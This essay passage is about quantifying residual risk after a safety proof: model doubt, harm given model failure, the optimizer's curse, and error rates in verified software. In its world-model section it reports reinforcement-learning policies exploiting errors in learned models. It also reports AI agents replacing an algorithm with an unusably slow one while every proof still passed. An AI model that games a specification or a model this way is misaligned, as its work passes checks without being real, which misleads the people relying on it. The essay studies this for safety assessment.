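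Safety engineers have reached the same result for machines that regulators have already certified. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider a system with a claimed 10⁻⁹ probability of catastrophic failure per use, such as one flight of a new aircraft type. They assume 99% confidence in the claim and a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ if the claim is wrong. This gives a bound of about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the claimed figure. They note that showing an even lower figure with the same confidence would not reduce the worst-case risk in early operation. If the developers had made a claim a thousand times weaker, 10⁻⁶, the bound would have been about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 10% higher.

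*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) illustrates this with hypothetical percentages. If 90% of new, properly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight and the other 10% turn out much worse, at 10⁻², then someone who boards a new model without further knowledge accepts a risk of up to about 10⁻³, to which the 10⁻⁷ contributes very little.

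A proof can greatly reduce risk even when lowering ε further adds almost nothing. In the plant example, the proof with ε = 10⁻⁶ removes 99% of the original risk, and lowering ε to 10⁻⁹ removes a further 0.01% of the original risk. The proof is valuable as long as the product of δ and h is well below the risk without a proof.

### A false claim is not an accident

A 1% probability that a safety claim is false is different from a 1% probability of an accident, though people often confuse the two. Engineers describe a protection system, such as one that shuts down a reactor, by its *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), the chance that it fails on any one occasion when it is needed. Suppose they claim a pfd below 10⁻³, but the real value is 2 × 10⁻³. The claim is false, but the system still works on average in 998 of 1,000 demands and has about an 82% chance of handling 100 demands without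 a failure. If the real pfd is instead 5 × 10⁻⁴, the claim is true, but the system could still fail on the first demand.

The probability that the proof's claim is false is at most δ, because the claim is true if the model is adequate and can also be true by luck if the model is inadequate.

To get from doubt about a claim to a probability of failure, an assessor has to say how bad things might be if the claim is false. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, treat the pfd as an unknown number and represent the assessor's beliefs by a density f(p) over its possible values. Her probability that the system fails on the next demand is then the average

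P(failure) = ∫ p f(p) dp

with p running from 0 to 1. Suppose two assessors both have 99% confidence that the pfd is 5 × 10⁻⁴. One thinks that it might otherwise be 2 × 10⁻³, and her probability of failure is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁴. The other thinks the system might otherwise fail every time, and his is about 1.05 × 10⁻², twenty times higher. Both have exactly 1% doubt in the claim that the pfd is below 10⁻³.

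If an assessor will say only that she has doubt x that the pfd is below y, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, work out the worst beliefs she could hold consistently with that. All the favourable probability sits at y itself, and all the doubt sits at 1, where the system always fails. The probability of failure is then

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

which is the formula for P(harm) with ε = y, δ = x and h = 1. It makes severe demands. Suppose the plant needs a probability of failure of at most 10⁻³. An engineer who wants to be on the safe side might establish a stronger claim, a pfd below 10⁻⁴, and hope that this settles the matter. By the worst-case formula, she needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. If the plant needs 10⁻⁵, she must have more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence or that anyone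 would believe them if they did.

Those demands come mostly from setting h to 1. Bloomfield and colleagues say one could instead argue that the claim can't be wrong by more than a factor of 100, though they think this is harder to defend. The pfd would then be no worse than 10⁻² even if the claim of 10⁻⁴ were false, and the required confidence would drop from 99.91% to about 91%.

They also asked 12 experts to judge a real safety function. The group was about 90% confident that its pfd was below 0.01, but the probability of failure implied by their beliefs was 0.01. Most of the experts gave most of their probability to low values, and the small remaining probability on high values raised the average to 0.01. The experiment was small, but it shows that the gap between confidence in a claim and a low probability of failure occurs in practice.

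### Whether the estimates are too rough to use

Nobody can measure δ directly, and h is usually even harder to measure. A critic could fairly say that the formula multiplies two guesses and presents the result as a probability. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* (autonomous vehicles), Strigini (2021) reports that engineers asked for such numbers respond that people shouldn't make them up and should put the effort into hazard analysis and good design. He disagrees. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives one reason to disagree. When doing nothing is one of the options, somebody has to choose, and in risk management the probabilities available for that choice are often imprecise, contested and based on expert judgement.

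That is a reason to use rough numbers if they help, but it doesn't show that they do. To find out, the assessor can put in ranges and compare the result with the risk limit she has to meet. For the plant, with ε = 10⁻⁶ and h = 1%, if she can say only that δ is between 0.1% and 10%, the total risk is between 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.0 × 10⁻³ per year. This range is very wide, but the plant passes for every δ she considers possible if the regulator requires a risk below 2 × 10⁻³, and fails for every such δ if the requirement is 10⁻⁵. Even at the pessimistic end, the risk is a tenth of the 1% she would face without the proof.

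Suppose instead that the requirement is 10⁻⁴, which falls inside the range. She can then solve the formula for the largest model doubt that meets a required risk R:

δ ≤ (R − ε) / (h − ε)

In this case the answer is 0.99%. She only needs to know whether δ is below about 1%, not whether it is 0.2% or 0.4%. She also knows that a tighter proof bound will hardly help, because even ε = 0 would raise the limit only to 1%. Ord and colleagues use the same method for the LHC to derive their 0.15% limit on h. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, also reports intervals instead of single estimates when there is little evidence.

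Sometimes the solution is to relax the requirement. The 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues describes how Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The plant's software-based protection system originally needed a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could provide more of the protection. Regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence. Nobody had a precise figure for the doubt about 10⁻⁴, but they could still see that it was too large for the original requirement and acceptable for the weaker one.

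If the range for δ straddles the requirement and nobody can narrow it, an assessor who has to decide can average over it. Suppose she finds δ = 0.1% and δ = 10% equally plausible. Her overall doubt is the mean, about 5%, which is half the high value but fifty times the low one. Being very unsure about δ therefore generally raises her estimate of the risk above the proof's figure.

Because δ and h are both uncertain, she needs the mean of their product. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) shows, for a similar pair of probabilities, that an assessor can multiply the two means if her beliefs about the probabilities are independent, but they often won't be. Suppose δ and h are each equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, so each has a mean of 1%. If they vary independently, the mean of δh is 10⁻⁴. If they are always both high or both low, because both depend on how well engineers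 understand the machine, the mean is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

Another approach is to bound each number separately. Rushby (2010) reports a result by Littlewood and Povyakalo in *What Does V&V Achieve?* (V&V is verification and validation). If an assessor is 95% confident that δ is below 10⁻³ and 95% confident that h is below 10⁻³, she can be at least 90% confident that δh is below 10⁻⁶, because the two doubts add up to at most 10%. Her overall figure for δh must also account for that 10% doubt. If δh averages 10⁻³ when her bound fails, the overall figure is about 10⁻⁴.

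Ord and colleagues even apply the objection to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and that people should accept the report's figure of one in a billion. If the remaining 10% goes to their own figure of one in a million, the average is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The objection does succeed when an assessor can't put any limit on δ or h, because she then can't use the formula to decide whether the plant is safe enough. She can still use it to put an upper limit on the benefit of a tighter proof. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ reduces the total by (1 − δ) times the difference, which is less than one in a million whatever δ and h are. If the plant has to meet a yearly risk of 10⁻⁴, she can spend the money on measuring the rod instead.

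## How likely harm is if the model is inadequate

In the plant example, h was 1% because that was the plant's yearly accident risk without a proof. Other values are just as easy to defend. The total risk depends as much on h as on δ, though people who warn that a model may be wrong often consider only δ.

### Assuming that harm is certain

An assessor who sets h to 1 can't understate the risk for a given δ, and she doesn't have to study what happens outside the model. This is sensible if δ is tiny, or if nothing else would prevent a disaster when the model fails.

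Usually, though, the result is far too high. Suppose she put the plant's annual risk of an accident at 1% before anyone attempted the proof, and her model doubt is 10%. With h = 1, she has to put the risk at 10% after the proof succeeds. The successful proof would have raised her estimate tenfold, even though nobody has changed the plant.

The earlier estimate of risk, r, can be used to check h. If the plant is fixed and a successful proof is not evidence of greater risk, the total probability of harm shouldn't exceed r. Since δh is part of that total, h should be at most r/δ. If r is 1% and δ is 10%, the limit is 10%. If δ is instead 1%, the limit is 100%, which doesn't constrain h.

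### Going back to the earlier estimate

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Even if he knew nothing else about the election, he would be much less confident than that, because political scientists get confused, programmers leave bugs and website staff swap candidates' names far more often than once in a billion times.

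Alexander says that without any information he would give the incumbent a 50% chance of losing. He would need strong evidence to move far from that, and a flaw in the model weakens the evidence, so his probability moves back towards 50%. If he thinks there is, for instance, a 1% chance that the model is worthless, he should give the incumbent about a 0.5% chance of losing, which is five million times the model's figure.

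Alexander then considers a lottery with a billion players, including Bob. He says that doubt about how lotteries work doesn't make Bob's chance of winning well above one in a billion. One in a billion was his starting estimate, and no argument has moved him away from it. Somebody may have rigged the draw, but Alexander has no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else.

That reply works as long as the possible flaws affect Bob the same way they affect every other player. If Bob's sister runs the draw, the possibility of rigging should raise our estimate of his chance. An assessor who applies Alexander's reasoning to a safety proof therefore has to ask what she believed before the proof and whether the flaws she worries about tend to cause harm.

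For the plant, using the earlier estimate gives h = 1%, which is too low if the flaws are themselves dangerous. A jammed rod both makes the reactor model inadequate and overheats the core, whereas a bug in an election model doesn't change anyone's vote. Suppose accident records show that 0.6 percentage points of the 1% yearly risk come from control errors that the proof rules out, and 0.4 points come from jams and other causes that the model omits. The risk remaining after the proof is then 0.4%. This is the product δh, so if δ is 1%, h is about 40%. The assessor needs this product, and the records here give it directly.

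### How a search finds the model's errors

The estimate can also be too low because people often use a model to choose a system as well as to check it. The choice can then favour systems that the model wrongly rates as safe.

Suppose a computer searches a million candidate policies for the plant, looking for one with a proved accident risk of at most 10⁻⁶ per year. The model is right about nearly everything, but it overestimates how much heat the coolant pump removes when a policy switches the pump on and off rapidly.

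| Candidate policies | Number | Yearly risk in the model | Real yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 1% | 1% |
| Very safe | 90 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Dependent on the pump error | 10 | 0 | 50% |

The engineers first test the model by trying out 1,000 random candidates. The chance that these include any of the ten bad policies is about 1%, so the model will almost certainly look perfect.

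The search then discards the ordinary policies, as it should. This leaves 100 policies with a valid proof, ten of which depend on the pump error. If the engineers pick one of the 100 at random, there is a 10% chance that the model is inadequate for their policy, and the real accident risk is about 5%. An ordinary policy without a proof would have had a fifth of that risk. If they instead pick the policy with the lowest risk in the model, they are certain to get one of the ten that depend on the error, and the real risk is 50%.

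So the search raises both δ and h. The chance that the model is wrong about a random candidate is one in 100,000. If the model is wrong about the chosen policy, the probability of harm is 50%, whereas the earlier estimate would suggest 1%.

The 50% is an assumption, but there is a reason to expect the search to find a policy worse than an ordinary one. Real precautions usually have drawbacks, such as lower power output. If the search also rewards power output, a policy that runs the core hot and relies on cooling that exists only in the model will score higher than one that keeps the core cool. Wherever an error in the model offers a substitute without the drawback, the search tends to drop the real precaution.

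### The optimizer's curse

A milder version of this effect occurs even when the errors are small and as often pessimistic as optimistic. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so she should expect the option she picks to be worth 0.85 less than she estimated. With ten options, the expected shortfall is 1.54.

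The option she picks has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which is zero on average.

The effect is weaker when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their article puts the expected disappointment at 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, instead of the 0.22 originally printed. At a spacing of three standard deviations, it is only 0.07. Errors that all the options share also weaken the effect, because they don't favour one option over another.

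The same argument applies to someone who picks the policy with the lowest estimated risk. On average, that policy will be more dangerous than estimated, but not necessarily more dangerous than a typical candidate. With the three options one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick. The optimizer's curse alone therefore justifies distrusting the proof bound, but not setting h above the earlier estimate. A higher h would require large errors that make dangerous policies look safe, like the one about the pump.

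Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayesian statistics to combine each estimate with a prior estimate, which pulls extreme figures towards what one expected beforehand. In the plant example, someone who knew that only about one policy in 10,000 is really that safe would be suspicious of an estimate of no risk at all. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from, a question that may have no good answer for a new kind of machine.

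### Policies that exploit learned models

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy by trial and error to earn a reward, provides experimental evidence. To save time and money, researchers often train the policy inside a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the result of each action. They can then run the policy in the real environment and compare its performance there with its performance in the model.

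*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration of a policy exploiting errors in its model, using a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. In the first experiments, the policy found ways to move that stopped the monsters in the model from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

They also varied the amount of randomness in the model. At the lowest setting, the policy survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, compared with 210 for random moves. The monsters in this version of the model never fired, whatever the player did, so the gap came more from a missing hazard than from the policy exploiting the model. Still, a correct proof about this model would have certified every policy as perfectly safe. In the real game, the trained policy did about as well as random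 moves, which fits the idea of going back to the earlier estimate.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) show in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that results can also get worse as a search goes on. They studied planners, which search for a sequence of actions that a learned model predicts will reach a goal. In one task, the planner has to get through a door between two rooms. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that look best in the model, samples new ones near those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator that stood in for the real world.

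On 148 problems, the planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, even though its plans kept looking better in the model. By round 30, the planner no longer solved 64 of the 122 problems it had solved at some point. Part of the cause was that the recorded positions in the training data didn't match the images. The model's predictions were almost no help in telling bad plans from good ones.

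Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, but the other six lost at most 8%.

The evidence from robot training is also mixed. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a video model that shows a robot grasping an object when the real robot would miss, so training rewards the miss. In simulated tests, an existing method that trains inside a learned model raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 50.9%, but the rate on the longest tasks was only 13.8% after training. WoVR's own method, which keeps imagined runs short and updates the model as the policy changes, reached 69.5%. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) reports that, on one set of tasks, training in the least accurate model improved success by only 0.8%, compared with 13.8% and 33.4% in two better models. In that case, training in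 a poor model was mostly wasted but didn't leave the robot worse off.

None of these experiments involved a safety proof, and a missed grasp doesn't count as an accident. The experiments support the claim that optimising against a flawed model can make the real result worse, but they don't give a value of h for a reactor.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, for systems with finitely many states and actions, practically every imperfect model ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round if the set of policies is rich enough. The two policies may differ by a negligible amount, so the paper also bounds the size of the mistake. Suppose a policy earns between 0 and 1 points per step, and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.001 at any step. Over a horizon of about 10 steps, the gap between two wrongly ranked policies can't exceed 0.1 points in both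 the model and reality, out of a possible 10. At 100 steps, the bound is 10 points out of 100. Someone still has to establish that the error is never larger than 0.001, and that claim could also be false.

Short horizons may explain some of the good results. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) found that a policy trained on short imagined runs earned similar rewards in the model and in the real environment. *Dream-MPC* (2026) likewise reports only small differences on one task, probably because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. A proof that a reactor stays safe for ten years relies on its model over a much longer horizon.

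### Checking a system and choosing one

A model may mispredict how systems chosen with its help will behave, even if it is accurate for systems that existed before it. *WoVR+* (2026) tested two robot policies on three tasks, 120 times each in a learned model and 120 times on the real robot, before training the policies in the model. The success rates agreed closely (correlation 0.97), but that doesn't guarantee close agreement for policies later trained in the model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits.

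The plant example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an engineer designs a single policy from long experience, without using the model, and it passes the proof. One in ten designs like hers is very safe, and one in 100,000 depends on the pump error. Given that her policy passed, the chance that it depends on the pump error is about 0.01%, and the accident risk is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. For a policy picked at random from those that passed the search, the risk was 5%, a thousand times higher, although the proof and the error in the model are the same.

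The difference comes from the mix of candidates, not from whether the design or the proof came first. Very safe policies are 10,000 times as common as exploiting ones among the engineer's designs, but only nine times as common in the search, so passing the proof is much weaker evidence of safety there. An engineer who keeps revising a failed design until it passes is also running a search, though a slower one. An assessor should therefore ask how many designs failed before this one passed, and whether the designers used the model to fix them.

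The controller for the reactor with one rod also came from the model. Its threshold of 547.92 degrees is about the highest temperature at which the rod can start moving and still keep the core from passing 550 degrees, if the equation is exactly right. Almost any error in the dangerous direction will therefore take the core past that limit.

### What lowers h

Safety margins help because they absorb moderate errors. If the rod starts moving at 546 degrees, the core peaks at about 547.9 degrees with the rod in the model and 549.9 with a rod that takes twice as long, so both peaks stay below the specification's limit of 550. The metal doesn't weaken until 560 degrees, and this second margin lowers h because the core can exceed the proved limit without weakening the metal.

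A margin means little unless we know how large the error could be, so Ben-Haim divides the margin by the possible error. Suppose the temperature limit is 560 degrees. A controller that peaks at 550 degrees, with a possible error of 2 degrees, has a margin of five times its error. Another peaks at 545 degrees but relies on an untested pump, which raises its possible error to 10 degrees, so its margin is only 1.5 times its error. The first controller is more robust even though it runs hotter.

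Searching for the controller with the lowest predicted peak can also use up the safety margin. Suppose many controllers have the same true peak, and the errors in their predicted peaks are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The controller with the lowest prediction will run about 3 degrees hotter than predicted if there are ten candidates. If there are a million, it will run nearly 10 degrees hotter, which is almost the whole gap between 550 and 560.

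Harm is also less likely if the model's errors overstate the danger. When Ha and Schmidhuber made their game model more random than the real game, the policy survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game, their best result. When they made the model even more random, survival in the real game fell to 753 steps. Another approach is to penalise a policy for entering states where the model's predictions are uncertain. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) point out in *RENEW* that this limits what the policy can learn to do. It also requires knowing where the model is unreliable, and Tian and colleagues found that scores meant to flag unfamiliar predictions were little better than guessing at identifying the failing plans.

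Physical limits on damage depend least on the model. If the core contains too little fuel to heat it above 560 degrees, no policy can overheat it, and h is zero for that accident. The assessor still has to trust the fuel calculation, but that calculation is much simpler than a model of the whole control system, and a search over policies can't change its result. Such a limit only covers the harm it was designed to prevent. For example, a robot arm too weak to break a finger can still knock over a pan of hot oil.

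## Estimating the probability that the model is inadequate

The examples so far assumed a value for δ, such as 1% for the plant and 5% for the reactor with one rod. An assessor defending such a figure can look up how often comparable work turned out to be wrong, ask experts, or compare the model with the real machine. She can also have the machine check the proof's assumptions while it runs, which catches some errors the other methods missed.

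### How often comparable work turns out wrong

Physicists who measure a constant such as the speed of light report an error range along with the value, and more precise measurements later show whether the range was wide enough. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that the reported ranges consistently understated the real errors. They counted surprises, meaning new results more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations away from the old value. If the ranges were right and the errors normally distributed, only about 2% of new results would be surprises. Systematic errors are hard to estimate because they shift every reading the same way, so repeating the measurement doesn't reveal them. The physicist has to judge how large they might be.

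Henrion and Fischhoff compare this bias with the overconfidence found in psychology experiments. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value typically falls outside it 20–45% of the time. Suppose the reactor's engineers are 98% sure that the rod takes between 0.8 and 2 units of time, and they prove the core safe for every time in that range. By their estimate, this parameter adds 2% to δ, but if their ranges are no better than those in the experiments, it adds ten to twenty times as much.

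Wider ranges help. If the errors are normally distributed, a range that misses 20% of the time must be about 1.8 times as wide to miss only 2% of the time, and one that misses 45% of the time must be three times as wide. The proof then has to cover the wider range, which may not be possible. Particle physicists made a similar correction after many announced effects failed to reappear, and they now take a discovery seriously only if chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in a million.

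Ord and colleagues looked for error rates in whole scientific arguments. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model put the rate at 0.1–1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions were due to honest mistakes. The rate of serious flaws is probably higher, because a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it. Smaller errors are much more common. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained a mistake, usually in rounding or copying.

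"Probing the Improbable" suggests a one in a thousand chance of error for each simple calculation, partly because hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong even when lives depend on them. A computer-checked proof avoids most such errors in the deduction, but somebody still has to copy the rod's speed into the model in the right units.

### What proofs about software have missed

Verified software is a closer comparison, because one can search a system with a finished proof for errors the proof missed. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues did this for IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none. In four widely used systems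 without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year.

They did find 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. The proof assumes that this layer behaves as specified, so these bugs are errors in the world model. For example, Verdi's developers assumed that a single read from the network returns a client's whole request, and the server crashed when only part of it arrived. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages.

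Three more bugs were in the verification tools. One of IronFleet's scripts overlooked the message that the prover had crashed, then reported that every program was correct, including programs that asserted a falsehood. The last two bugs were in specifications. In IronFleet, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. (IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover this.)

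Not every fault makes the proved conclusion false, so δ need not be close to 1 even though all three systems had at least one fault. Five of the 11 shim bugs produced wrong results. The other six only crashed or stalled servers, and neither Verdi nor Chapar came with a proof that its servers would keep responding.

Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests aimed at the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses one bug in each of the three systems, so every system would still have a fault after passing the tests. These faults are fairly mild. One requires a server to fall more than 500,000 requests behind, one is in an example program for clients, and one appears only when somebody interrupts the verifier. Here, testing would hardly change the probability that a system has some fault, but the remaining faults would be much less dangerous.

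Newer studies of cryptographic software found a similar pattern. The preprint *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries whose developers had verified parts of the code. Nine were in code that no proof covered, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were errors in the specifications and proofs, such as a wrong constant in a decompression step.

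Bhargavan (2026), who helped build HACL\*, a verified library used in Firefox and Linux, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the project found errors in its specifications twice in nine years. Users more often found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, around 1% of the total. He also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library. The June revision of Kobeissi's preprint counts all four of its specification and proof errors as bugs in libcrux's verified code, so a young library's clean record may not last.

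These studies count faults but not the places where a fault could have occurred. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports both. It tests whether AI agents can write verified code, using a collection of 43 software projects with 2,705 formal specifications. After people had reviewed every specification by hand, two AI agents tried to prove specifications wrong and found 38 defects in nine of the projects. In one project, one specification required a function to accept the character "=" and another required the same function to reject it. Most of the other defects came from a mistranslated definition or a missing condition. The first attempt to repair one group of specifications was also wrong, and the second agent caught the error.

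The overlap between the two agents' lists helps estimate how many defects remain. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33, Codex found 30, and 25 were on both lists, so they found 38 between them. Claude found 25 of Codex's 30, or 83%. If it also found 83% of all the defects, there are about 33 / 0.83 ≈ 40 in total, and about two are still undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

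The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the agents search independently and that all defects are equally easy to find. If some defects are hard for both agents to find, more will remain than estimated. The agents also could not detect a specification that was consistent but left something out. In one project, AI agents replaced a fast algorithm with one far too slow to use, and every proof still succeeded because no specification mentioned speed.

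### Which track record fits

The studies report very different rates, partly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ord and colleagues | Biomedical papers retracted | 0.006% |
| Ord and colleagues | The same, adjusted for weaker scrutiny | 0.1–1% |
| Ye and colleagues | Single specifications | 1.4% |
| Ord and colleagues | Statistical results in two leading journals | 11% |
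| Ye and colleagues | Whole software projects | 21% |
| Fonseca and colleagues | Whole verified systems | 3 of 3 |

An assessor needs the probability that anything in her model is wrong in a way that matters, so she should prefer studies that report how many whole systems contain a defect. She can't easily calculate that probability from the defect rate for single parts. The average project in Vero has 63 specifications. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of being defective, about 59% of projects that size would contain a defect. The actual share of projects with a defect is 21%, because the defects cluster, with at least 16 of the 38 defects in a single project.

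She should also ask how much the systems had already been checked. The specifications in Vero had passed a human review. The three systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined were research prototypes, so their fault rates are probably too pessimistic an estimate for a model that an independent team has tested for years. But every rate in the table includes only the faults that somebody found.

No single track record covers the whole reactor model. The history of physical constants is a reasonable guide to the rod's measured speed, and the software studies give some indication of the reliability of the code that reads the thermometer and commands the rod. Neither shows how often engineers leave out an entire mechanism, as the designers of Castle Bravo did with lithium-7. The assessor might estimate 2% for the rod's speed after widening the range, 5% for the connecting code after testing it,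 and 3% for missing mechanisms, which she has to judge without a track record. Together these make δ at most 10%.

### Asking experts

To elicit a probability from an expert, an interviewer first has to agree with her on a precise event, such as "at some point next year the core will do something the model rules out" rather than the vague "the model is good". The interviewer can then offer her a choice between two bets. One wins her a prize if the model turns out to be adequate, and the other wins her the same prize if she draws a white ball from an urn with 95 white balls and 5 black ones. If she prefers the urn, her confidence in the model is below 95%, and the interviewer replaces white balls with black ones until she has no preference between the bets.

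Before an expert estimates the probability that the model is inadequate, it helps to have her imagine that it has failed and explain why, because people who have just built a model tend to think of reasons why it works. If there are several experts, the interviewer should first ask them separately, so that the first answer doesn't influence the others. If three equally credible experts give probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 3.7%. Nearly all of that comes from the most worried expert, so the interviewer should next find out what that expert knows.

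The expert's number is only useful if she is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the claims she calls 90% probable turn out to be true. Many people are poorly calibrated. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and especially prone to false positives, even though they have strong incentives to get these judgements right. Friedman thinks the problem is tractable.

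The record of the physical constants suggests that people with technical training can be overconfident too, not just national security officials. An assessor can correct for an expert's overconfidence if she has the expert's past answers and knows which were right. Suppose an engineer said she was 95% sure of each of 200 earlier claims, and 160 of them were true. When the engineer says she is 95% sure that the reactor model is adequate, the assessor should probably treat this as 80%, which raises δ from 5% to 20%. This works only if the earlier claims were similar to the new one. Engineers find out quickly whether a part fits, but they may never find out whether a model was adequate for a rare accident.

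### A probability that nobody has argued for

An expert may also settle on 1% because it sounds modest. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises a version of this move in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), which discusses longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Some arguments for longtermism rely on the claim that the risk of human extinction is high today but will soon fall and stay very low for perhaps a million years. When critics say there is little evidence for this, defenders sometimes reply that even a 1% chance would be enough, because so much is at stake.

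Thorstad objects that the 1% needs evidence too. He notes that anyone can invent dramatic claims about the future, such as that everyone will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. Most of these claims exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and nearly all of the probabilities must be tiny. He concludes that a strong claim without evidence should get a negligible probability by default.

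Estimates of δ, the probability that the model is wrong, can also be arbitrary. A critic who says there is "surely a 1% chance" that the model is wrong, and who assumes that harm is then certain, will find a 1% risk in any system without having looked at it. A developer who sets δ at 0.1% because the plant then passes isn't basing the number on the plant either. Even an honest assessor can reach an arbitrary total if she gives 1% to every fault she can think of. With 20 faults, her total doubt is up to 20%. If she then splits "sensor fault" into five kinds at 1% each, that limit rises to 24%, though nothing about the plant has changed.

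The objection is weaker against δ than against the claims Thorstad had in mind, because those require several surprising things to be true together. A model can be inadequate if any one of its many assumptions fails, and the software studies show that this happens often. The objection is stronger against a high value of h if nobody has described how the harm would come about.

Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works and that his 1% was an illustration. He is right that showing a model is probably adequate doesn't show that the remaining risk is small enough. But an illustrative figure can't establish whether a plant meets a limit of 10⁻⁴ per year.

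Thorstad asks for direct arguments that justify giving the claim a nontrivial probability. The figure for δ should depend on evidence that could have turned out differently. A figure of 1% is not an estimate of δ if the assessor would have written it whether or not the model matched the last thousand rod insertions.

### Comparing the model with the machine

Engineers can get such evidence by running the machine and checking after each trial whether it did anything that the model rules out. Let p be the probability of such a departure on one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that n trials show no departure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is really 10⁻³ or more. Then the probability of n clean trials is at most 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% or less once

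n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

After 4,603 clean trials, the engineers can claim with 99% confidence that p is below 10⁻³. If p were 10⁻³ or higher, they would have had at least a 99% chance of seeing a departure. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the number of trials needed is about 4.6 / p. A limit of 10⁻⁶ takes about 4.6 million clean trials, and 10⁻⁹ takes 4.6 billion. If one of the trials shows a departure, the total needed for 10⁻³ rises from 4,603 to about 6,600.

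This "99% confidence" describes the test, and it can differ from the assessor's own probability that p is below 10⁻³. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that p is 10⁻³ and gives the other 10% to 10⁻⁴. A run of 4,603 clean trials has a 1% chance in the first case and a 63% chance in the second. After seeing such a run, she should still give p = 10⁻³ a probability of about 12%, which is 0.9 × 0.01 divided by (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.63).

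If she instead started with every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible, the test would leave her 99% sure that p is below 10⁻³. But after n clean trials, the probability that the next k will all be clean would be (n + 1) / (n + k + 1), so she should give only about even odds that the next 4,603 trials will all be clean.

δ is a probability for a whole period of use, so it has to be calculated from the departure rate p and the number of uses in that period. If the rod goes in 100 times a year and p is 10⁻³, the chance of at least one departure in a year is about 9.5%. To get that down to about 1%, the engineers have to show that p is below 10⁻⁴, which takes 46,050 clean trials.

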